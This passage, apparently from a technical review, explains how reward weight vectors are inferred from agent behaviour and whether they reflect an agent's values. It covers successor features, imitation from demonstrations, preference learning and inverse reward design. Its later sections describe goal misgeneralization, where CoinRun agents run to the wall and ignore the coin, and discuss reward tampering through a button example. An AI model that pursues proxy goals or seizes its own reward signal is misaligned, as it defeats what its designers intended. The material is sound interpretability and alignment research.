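This w* describes how the learner has to change to match the expert, not what the expert's reward is. If the expert is the commuter on the route (4, 3) and the learner takes (6, 5), then w* = (−0.71, −0.71), which penalises coffee although the commuter likes it. If the learner takes (3, 1) instead, then w* = (0.45, 0.89), which rewards walking although the commuter dislikes it. Once the learner matches the expert, the formula no longer gives a direction.

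Inferring the weight vector from behaviour works well for imitation. Jain and colleagues tested their method and its competitors on ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with one demonstration per task. Their method learned its features while learning to imitate, and it received only the expert's states, not its actions. Its mean normalised return was 16% higher than that of its competitors, even though two of them were given the actions.

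### Learning weights from other agents

Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, recover both weights and features from behaviour. Their agent shares an environment with others, such as drivers on the same road. It sees what each of them does but not their rewards. It gives every other agent k a separate forecast ψₖ and weight vector wₖ, while all of them share the features φ. Training alternates between two steps:

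1. Adjust ψₖ and wₖ so that the random-choice rule above gives agent k's observed actions a high probability.
2. Adjust φ and ψₖ to bring φ(s,a) close to ψₖ(s,a) − γψₖ(s′,a′), where s′ and a′ are the next state and action.

The second step, *inverse temporal-difference learning*, uses the Bellman equation for successor features to work out the features from forecasts that explain the behaviour. This reverses ordinary training, which learns the forecasts from the features. The estimated reward of agent k is then φ·wₖ.

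Filos and colleagues tested the estimates by training a new agent on each inferred reward and measuring its return under the true reward. The returns in the table are scaled so that an agent trained on the true reward scores 1. GAIL, an adversarial method, also infers a reward, while behavioural cloning and SQIL learn only to imitate.

| Method | Roundabout (driving) | CoinGrid (coloured coins) | FruitBot (video game) |
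|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse temporal-difference learning | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| GAIL | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| SQIL | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

The inferred rewards were clearly useful in the driving task. In FruitBot, which the agents saw as raw pixels, every method fell far short of the true reward. Each result is an average of only three runs.

In CoinGrid, one learned feature responded mainly to red coins, another to green and a third to yellow, so the weights on these features were close to a list of colour preferences. An ℓ1 penalty on the weights encouraged this separation.

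In the full method, the observing agent also fits a weight vector to its own rewards, then applies GPI to both its own forecasts and those of the other agents. On new CoinGrid tasks, it reached the maximum reward after one episode, while SQIL took 100. Learning from its own rewards also improved its model of the other agents. In the roundabout, it predicted about 95% of their actions on held-out data, compared with just over 80% for behavioural cloning.

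A perfect fit still doesn't identify the reward. Filos and colleagues prove that the method recovers

r(s,a)/ν + F(s) − γF(s′)

where r is the demonstrator's true reward, ν measures how randomly it acts, and F can be any bounded function of the state. The F terms appear because adding the same number to the values of all the actions in a state doesn't change the choice between them. Suppose γ = 0.9 and F is 10 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. The inferred reward then contains −9 for entering the kitchen and +10 for leaving it. After discounting the exit by one step, these cancel exactly, so they have no effect on the best policy. But a reader of the reward map could easily conclude that the agent dislikes going into the kitchen.

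The coordinates of wₖ are also specific to the features the observer learned, so comparing them one by one with an agent's stored weights would be meaningless. It makes more sense to hold the agent's own features and forecasts fixed and fit only the weights to its choices. The F terms can then appear in the fit only to the extent that a weighted sum of those features can express them.

In *Basis for Intentions*, Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022) present BASIS, a method that infers a weight vector from an expert's behaviour. The agent first learns features, forecasts and weights by practising several tasks with known rewards. When it watches an expert at a new task, it keeps the features, starts from its old forecasts and the average of its old weight vectors, and adjusts both to explain the expert's actions. The features already describe what mattered in earlier tasks, so they narrow down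 what the expert might want.

In one test, the agent practised picking a single type of fruit per task. The expert then gathered 80% red fruit, 20% orange and no green, a mixture the agent had never practised. The other tests involved simulated drivers, each with its own target speed, lane and following distance. Abdulhai and colleagues compared BASIS with two established methods, IQL and IQ-Learn, and with a version that practised on other experts' demonstrations instead of rewards.

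- **Predicting the reward.** In the fruit task, BASIS had a smaller error after 100 demonstrations than the other methods had after 1,000. On the highway, a single demonstration was enough to beat them.
- **Earning the reward.** BASIS outperformed the other methods' final results with less than a third of the demonstrations. Even after 10,000 demonstrations of the fruit task, though, its return was 15 below the expert's 40.
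- **Matching the behaviour.** On the highway, where the expert preferred the left lane, BASIS kept to that lane 80% of the time and IQ-Learn 60%.

Removing either the practice tasks or the successor features made the results worse. The method depends on practice tasks that are relevant to the expert's task, and someone has to design them.

### Finding a task vector from a demonstration

A behavioural foundation model already has a family of policies, so imitating an expert only requires finding the right z. *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models* (Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2024) does this in several ways with a forward-backward model, including searching for the z whose policy gives the expert's actions the highest probability, or for the z whose successor features match the expert's.

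The fastest method averages the model's learned state embeddings over the demonstration and uses the result as z, so it needs no search. Using this average is equivalent to rewarding each state in proportion to how much more common it is in the demonstration than in the pre-training data. The scores below are percentages of the expert's return after a single demonstration, and the times exclude pre-training.

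| Method | Score | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning with a new network | 31% | 3 h 14 min |
| Best conventional method (TD3-IL) | 70% | 7 h 3 min |
| Behavioural cloning by searching for z | 68% | 1 min |
| Averaging the embeddings | 69% | Under 5 s |

Cloning through z probably does so much better than ordinary cloning because it searches far fewer policies. Training optimizes each one for some reward, which rules out most of the erratic policies that might also fit a single demonstration.

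However, the averaged vector is a poor guide to the expert's aim. Suppose an expert spends nine steps in a corridor and one in the kitchen where the trip ends, and both places are equally common in the pre-training data. The implied reward for the corridor is then nine times that for the kitchen. Averaging therefore suits a continuing movement such as walking better than a trip with a destination. It also ignores the order of the states, but Pirotta and colleagues say this caused no trouble in their tests because the states included speeds.

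### Preferences between two clips

People can also compare two short clips of behaviour and say which they prefer. Let Φ_A and Φ_B be the total features in clips A and B. The *Bradley–Terry model*, the usual assumption in this field, gives the probability of preferring A as

1 / (1 + exp(−(Φ_A − Φ_B)·w))

This is the same random-choice rule as before, but it uses the features that occurred instead of forecasts. The weights now describe the preferences of the person judging the clips, not the goals of the agent in them, so clips of a clumsy robot can be as informative as clips of an expert.

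Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, use such comparisons to find z in a forward-backward model. They show that if the reward is linear in the model's features, they can fit z directly to the preferences without a separate reward model. The fitting problem is convex as long as the features stay fixed, so every local optimum is also a global optimum.

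In the main tests, a program simulated the judge by comparing the true returns of the clips, and each task had 2,000 comparisons. The table gives average returns over four tasks for each simulated body. OPRL is a strong earlier method that does train a reward model.

| Body | OPRL | Fitting z only | Fitting z and the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 |
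| Point mass | 338 | 69 | 571 |

Fitting z alone beat OPRL with the walker but failed almost completely with the point mass, which has to reach one of four corners. Yang and colleagues explain that pre-training uses random task vectors, so the fitted z can end up far from the vectors of the clips that people compared. Their full method therefore adjusts the model together with z. This improves behaviour but also changes the features, so the new z isn't comparable with a vector from before the adjustment.

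With the full method, cutting the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200 reduced the quadruped's return by only about 10%. The method still outperformed its rivals when a fifth of the answers were reversed. With real human judgements of robot manipulation, it scored higher than two earlier methods on two of three datasets, although one of those leads was only 71 to 70.

### When the demonstrator is not optimal

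The methods above that infer weights from a demonstrator's choices assume that the demonstrator acts nearly optimally under its own weights. The random-choice rule allows mistakes but assumes that they are rarer the more reward they lose, and the Bradley–Terry model assumes the same about a judge's mistakes. Feature matching can copy a poor demonstrator without this assumption, but it also copies the mistakes.

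The strict constraint (ψ_A − ψ_B)·w ≥ 0 assumes that the agent never makes a mistake. Suppose the commuter normally chooses as in the first two rows of the earlier table but once takes the long route, (6, 5). The first constraint now applies in both directions, so w_length = −w_coffee. If the commuter also once takes (3, 1), the second constraint becomes w_length = −2w_coffee. Only w = 0 satisfies both equations, so after two mistakes the observer has lost everything it had learned about the weights.

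With the random-choice rule, a wrong guess about how random the choices are overall is less serious. If the commuter's true weights were (−3, 2) but the choices were twice as random as the observer assumed, the frequencies would be the same as before and the estimate would again be (−1.5, 1), which has the right direction but the wrong length. A long inferred vector can therefore mean either that the agent has strong preferences or that it chooses with little randomness.

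Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis estimate the amount of randomness in the agent's behaviour together with the reward, and get a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single answer. They report accurate estimates even for agents that act sub-optimally, and the policies they computed from these estimates earned more of the agents' own reward than the agents' policies did. An observer can infer only the ratio of the weights to the randomness from behaviour, so separating the two requires prior assumptions.

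Systematic mistakes can reverse the sign of an inferred weight. The earlier agent at the junction, with w = (1, −1), wants coffee and wants to avoid food. If it has only the food-seeking policy, it goes left, with a forecast of 2 coffees and 5 portions of food. An observer may assume that it could also have gone right to seek coffee, with a forecast of (2, 0). The difference is (0, 5), so the observer concludes that 5w_food ≥ 0 and that the agent doesn't mind food. Seeing the agent repeat this choice would make the observer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

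The observer avoids this mistake by considering only the policies available to the agent. Under the food-seeking policy, going right has a forecast of (0, 4), so the choice implies 2w_coffee + w_food ≥ 0, which the true weights satisfy. An engineer can get the list of available policies from a successor-feature agent, but someone watching a person or an animal has to guess it.

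## Whether the vector states what the agent values

The reward weights can be read as a successor-feature agent's values because they determine how it ranks its options. In their article about the commuter, Barreto and colleagues interpret the weighting of coffee against distance as the agent's preferences. But most agents get these weights by fitting predicted rewards to observed ones, and people don't normally say that a regression model has values. Whether we describe the weights as values or as fitted estimates affects what we expect the agent to do when the rewards or its surroundings change.

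### Taste, price and availability

In their 2016 paper, Barreto and colleagues suggest several meanings for w. For the animal with shifting thirst and hunger, w reflects "the taste of the agent". For a producer that sells several goods, w is a list of current prices, which can change while the production line stays the same. They add that the environment may also change, in which case a weight indicates how available a feature is as well as how desirable it is.

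Suppose one feature counts visits to a café and each cup of coffee brings a reward of 1. If the café always has coffee, the weight on visits is 1. If it runs out on half of mornings, a visit brings 0.5 on average, so the fitted weight is 0.5. The weight would also be 0.5 if the café never ran out but each cup brought half the reward, so a reader who sees only the weight can't tell these cases apart. Similarly, when the café closes for good, the agent can keep its old forecasts of visits and set the weight to zero, as it would if coffee no longer brought reward.

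One argument for calling the weights the agent's values is that they guide its actions much as desires do in ordinary explanations of behaviour. The agent multiplies every forecast by the weights, and overwriting them can redirect it, as it did in the coffee-and-food grid. An argument against is that the agent corrects the weights whenever a reward differs from its prediction, which is closer to how people revise their beliefs than how they change their tastes.

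The difference affects behaviour once coffee stops bringing reward. An agent that updates its weights with a learning rate of 0.5 halves the coffee weight after every cup, from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and soon stops seeking coffee. It is better described as pursuing reward, with w as its latest estimate of what brings reward. An agent with frozen weights goes on collecting coffee indefinitely, so it pursues coffee itself. A behavioural foundation model that keeps its inferred vector for the whole task resembles the agent with frozen weights.

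### A coin that always lies beside a wall

Even a perfect fit can give the agent a preference that nothing in its experience supports. Suppose an agent must collect a coin in a game, and the coin lies against the end wall in every training level. At that spot the coin feature is 1, the wall feature is 2 and the reward is 1. Everywhere else all three are 0. Any weights that satisfy w_coin + 2w_wall = 1 then fit the data exactly.

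| Weights (coin, wall) | Coin beside the wall | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (3, −1) | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| (0.2, 0.4) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The vector in the last row is the shortest, so many least-squares routines return it. The online update also reaches it when started from (0, 0), because every correction is a multiple of (1, 2). In a new level with a coin in the middle and a bare wall at the end, an agent with these weights prefers the wall by 0.8 to 0.2.

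This preference comes from the units of the features. The shortest solution divides the reward in proportion to the squared feature values, which here are 1 and 4. If the designer had recorded the coin as 3 instead of 1, the coin alone would be worth 0.69 and the wall alone 0.31, and the agent would go for the coin. As with the two cafés, error bars would show the problem. With a standard normal prior on each weight, the coin alone is worth 0.2 ± 0.9 and the wall alone 0.8 ± 0.9.

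The vector can accurately describe what the agent pursues even when it misdescribes what the designer rewarded. A reader who takes (0.2, 0.4) as the agent's aim will correctly predict that it runs to the wall, but would be wrong to take it as a description of the reward on any level where the coin and the wall are apart.

A few informative transitions are enough to correct the weights. If 2 out of 100 rewarded transitions contain a coin without a wall, ordinary least squares gives the coin a weight of 1 and the wall a weight of 0. Even with a ridge penalty of λ = 1, the weights are 0.69 for the coin and 0.31 for the wall, so the agent prefers the coin.

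### Goal misgeneralization

The example simplifies CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs from left to right past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always next to the wall at the right end, then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, which occurs when an agent in a new situation remains competent but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

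Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the new levels without information about rewards there, and still came to pursue the coin.

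CoinRun agents have no reward weight vector, but they have a *critic*, a network that estimates values, and an *actor*, which chooses actions. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for images with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have expected it to stop. Behavioural foundation models for robots also have a policy network separate from the evaluator, so the same mismatch could occur in them.

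In a successor-feature agent, wrong forecasts can cause the same failure as wrong weights. Suppose the weights are correct, (1, 0), but the agent learned its forecasts in levels where running right always led to a coin. In a new level with the coin on a ledge, it may still forecast 1 coin for running right, and only 0.2 coins for jumping to the ledge because it has never practised the jump. It then runs right, as an agent with weights of (0.2, 0.4) would, but inspecting w would not reveal the error.

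The weights are less vulnerable to proxies that come before the reward. In another of Langosco and colleagues' environments, a maze with keys and chests, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was useful. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents still went out of their way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest. A regression on immediate rewards would not credit the keys, because picking up a key is a separate transition from opening a chest and earns no reward. The fitted weights for keys and chests would be (0, 1), although the agent's stored policies might still collect too many keys. The wall, by contrast, got credit because it appeared in the same transition as the reward.

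### Weights as evidence of what the designer wants

Weights that a designer writes by hand can go wrong in a similar way, because the designer only checks them in the situations that come to mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who sets a robot's weights for grass, dirt and the target. The robot later meets lava, which was not on any training map, so any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training. The lava weight in the vector is therefore no evidence that the engineer considers lava harmless.

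Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written weights w̃ as an observation from which the robot has to infer the true weights. Their method has three steps:

1. Work out how a robot with weights w̃ would behave in the training environment, and add up the features it would collect. The total, φ̃, is an undiscounted version of that policy's successor features.
2. Assume that designers tend to choose weights whose behaviour in training does well by the true weights w. The probability of choosing w̃ is then proportional to exp(β w·φ̃), where β measures how good the designer is at this.
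3. Use Bayes' rule to turn this into a distribution over the true weights:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the prior, and Z(w) sums the same exponential over every weight vector the designer could have written. Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for each vector, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. One of their approximations treats the robot's training behaviour as β expert demonstrations and applies inverse reinforcement learning.

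The written weights affect the formula only through the behaviour they produce in training. All five vectors in the coin-and-wall table give the coin beside the wall a value of 1, so with equal priors the method assigns them equal probability of being the true weights. The robot then chooses the option with the best worst case across these vectors. A coin alone could be worth −1 and a wall alone −2, so the robot goes to a coin beside a wall if the level contains one.

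Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with two terrain sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor read some cells as the target and the other read them as grass. A robot that took its weights literally went to these cells, while the cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. The cautious robot also entered lava less often, even when it had no feature for lava and received only 50 raw measurements per cell. But it avoids everything unfamiliar, including things the designer would have liked.

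w̃ predicts such a robot's behaviour poorly, because the robot acts on the whole distribution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the distribution to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea by having the designer compare candidate reward functions, and allows the features to be learned instead of hand-coded.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a formal model of agents that optimise proxy rewards, assumes that once the true reward is known, the proxy carries no further information about the environment. Fitted weights can violate this assumption. The coin-and-wall agent would have learned different weights if its training levels had been laid out differently, even with the same true reward.

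### What the vector leaves out

A vector has no entry for anything outside φ. If a delivery robot has no feature for frightened pedestrians, its weights can't show whether the designer decided they didn't matter or forgot them. An agent can also have objectives that the vector doesn't include, as two models for humanoid bodies show.

Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, present FB-CPR, a forward-backward method that also learns from about 29 hours of recorded human movement. Its policy network learns to maximise

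ψ(s,a,z)·z + αQ(s,a,z)

The first term is the usual value of the task. The second is a separate estimate of how human-like the agent's future movements will be. It comes from a *discriminator*, a network that learns to distinguish the agent's states from those in the recordings. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

Many reward functions don't fully specify how the body should move. A reward for speed, for example, may not specify what to do with the arms. Tirinzoni and colleagues asked 50 people to compare FB-CPR with TD3, a standard algorithm that they trained separately for each task. On 45 reward tasks, the raters found FB-CPR more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 more human-like in 4%. FB-CPR earned only 61% as much reward, but the raters judged that the two solved the tasks about equally often. FB-CPR probably lost some reward because it moved in a more human-like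 way, although an agent that hasn't trained on the specific task would likely earn less anyway.

The human-likeness term also takes z as an input, because the discriminator compares each policy with recordings whose own vectors are similar. The vector affects the policy both as reward weights and as a label for a style of movement. When Tirinzoni and colleagues removed ψ·z from the policy's objective, performance fell on both reward tasks and imitation, so the weights contribute. But an agent trained without ψ·z still receives a z and acts on it, even though z no longer serves as reward weights for its policy.

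An operator can't override the human-likeness term by increasing the task's reward. Doubling a reward function doubles the inferred vector, but scaling the vector back to its standard length removes the difference. Losing the scale is harmless when the policy serves only the task reward. With a second objective, the relative scale of the two determines which takes priority, and α has already fixed that balance during training.

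*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method for a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, and adds a third term to protect the hardware.

| Part of the policy's objective | What it favours | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| ψ·z | The task | 1 |
| Style estimate | Human-like movement | 0.05 |
| Penalty estimate | Keeping within joint limits, not slipping, not hitting its own body and similar constraints | 0.02 |

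The penalties can add up even though their coefficients look small. The penalty for exceeding a joint limit has a weight of −10. With γ = 0.98, one unit of violation at every step gives a total discounted penalty of 10 × 50 = 500, or 10 after multiplication by 0.02. The policy should therefore accept a permanent violation only if it raises ψ·z by more than 10. The 256 entries of z describe only the task and include none of these penalty terms.

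The robot's response to a shove shows that the inferred reward map leaves out much of its behaviour. Li and colleagues gave it the vector for standing with its arms stretched out sideways and then pushed it. It drew in its arms, took several quick steps, slowed down and returned to the pose. They attribute such natural recoveries mainly to the learning method, the human-likeness reward and the penalties.

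The vector in BFM-Zero also depends on more than the reward function. When Li and colleagues inferred it from different samples of states, a single reward for raising the arms produced several vectors and visibly different behaviours. In another comparison, states from recorded human movement gave better results for walking forwards, backwards and sideways, while states from the robot's own training gave better results for turning and crouching. Tuning the vector for return can make it an even less accurate description of the task. With 4 kilograms attached to its torso, the robot failed to balance on one leg using its original vector and had a collision within 5 seconds. Using a tuned vector, it balanced for more than 15 seconds. The tuning compensated for the load, but the goal stayed the same.

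### Does the agent want the reward?

Alexander Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that training an agent with rewards need not make it want rewards. When a reward arrives, the learning algorithm strengthens the computations that led to it. Reward therefore shapes the network, but the trained network need not represent reward at all. An agent rewarded for collecting coins might end up pursuing coins, walls or movement to the right.

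Turner concludes that even a very capable agent would not necessarily try to seize control of its own reward signal. Training may never have reinforced such behaviour, and an agent that cares about coins could foresee that tampering would make it care about something else. He later clarified that the essay is about policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which was also used to train the CoinRun agents.

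A successor-feature agent is different because it explicitly maximises the forecast sum of φ·w. Whether this amounts to pursuing reward depends on the features. Suppose the coffee-and-food agent, with weights of (1, −1), can press a button that gives it a reward of 100. Pressing the button involves neither coffee nor food, so φ is (0, 0) and the agent has no reason to press it. If it presses the button by accident, the online update changes the weights by α(100 − 0)·(0, 0), which is zero. Turner's conclusion holds for this agent, which learned from rewards to pursue coffee but ignores a far larger reward that its features don't represent.

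If the agent also has a feature for button presses, with a starting weight of zero, a single accidental press raises that weight to 50 when α = 0.5. Once its forecasts include the button, the agent will prefer pressing it to any likely amount of coffee. Updating the explicit vector has turned the agent into a reward-seeker after one experience. Freezing the weights beforehand would have prevented this.

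Turner's argument is relevant again when a separate policy network chooses the actions. This network trains on ψ·z instead of the reward, but it only has to score well in the training states. It need not represent ψ·z or maximise it in other states. Similarly, the CoinRun actor did not stop where its critic's estimate was highest.

### Tests that separate the explanations

If an agent passes a coin on its way to a wall, its behaviour alone doesn't reveal why. An engineer can overwrite the weights, and can also use the agent's own forecasts to infer weights from its choices. The table shows what to expect under each of three possible causes.

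| Cause | Stored weights (coin, wall) | After setting them to (1, 0) | After setting them to (−1, 0) | Weights inferred from behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regression credited the wall | (0.2, 0.4) | Goes to the coin | Avoids the coin and ignores the wall | Match the stored weights |
| The agent wrongly forecasts a coin at the wall | (1, 0) | Still goes to the wall | Avoids the wall | Compatible with the stored weights |
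| A strong separate objective favours the wall | (1, 0) | Still goes to the wall | Still goes to the wall | Favour the wall, unlike the stored weights |

If an observer used the true outcomes instead of the agent's forecasts, the agent that expects a coin at the wall would appear to value walls, although it is trying to get coins.

All these tests need situations in which the coin and the wall are apart, and the engineer should freeze the weights so that the agent doesn't refit them during the test. These situations only distinguish between features that someone thought to separate. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, they found that their agents didn't pursue it, but they needed the permeable wall to tell whether the agents were running to the wall or to the right. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose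 the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more to it than shape, which the training rewards could not have revealed.

Describing the vector as the agent's values is reasonable if overwriting it redirects the agent as predicted and the stored weights match the inferred ones across many such splits.

### Agents without an explicit vector

Most agents have no reward weights to overwrite, so researchers have to look for goals and plans in the network's activity. They often use a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a property from this activity.

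*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent has no explicit model of the game. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. When drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets, and the routes improved when the agent had extra time to compute before moving.

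Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent uses these plans by building levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' weight vectors to the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and point the agent towards the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random vectors, all layers |
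|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| A box's | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

The plans therefore influence the agent's behaviour, but they show only where each box will go. Reward weights would show how many extra moves the agent would make to save a box, without showing any route.

A language model's prompt can state the goal, but like z in BFM-Zero, it doesn't fully describe the agent's aims. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, navigate grid mazes to a goal square. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key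 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games.

They also used probes to reconstruct the model's internal map of the maze. A non-linear probe correctly identified the contents of about 70% of squares, while a linear one identified only 39% on medium-sized grids. The estimated position of the goal was off by less than two squares on average. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, an average of 58% were right on the reconstructed map. Many of the errors therefore probably came from an inaccurate map rather than a different goal.

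Reading the goal was easier than changing it. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the network's activity with its activity in a maze where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they did this in all layers at once and at particular positions in the text. They saw no effect when they edited a single layer at the positions where the probes had found the map. In a behavioural foundation model, by contrast, an operator can overwrite the same vector that a reader inspects.
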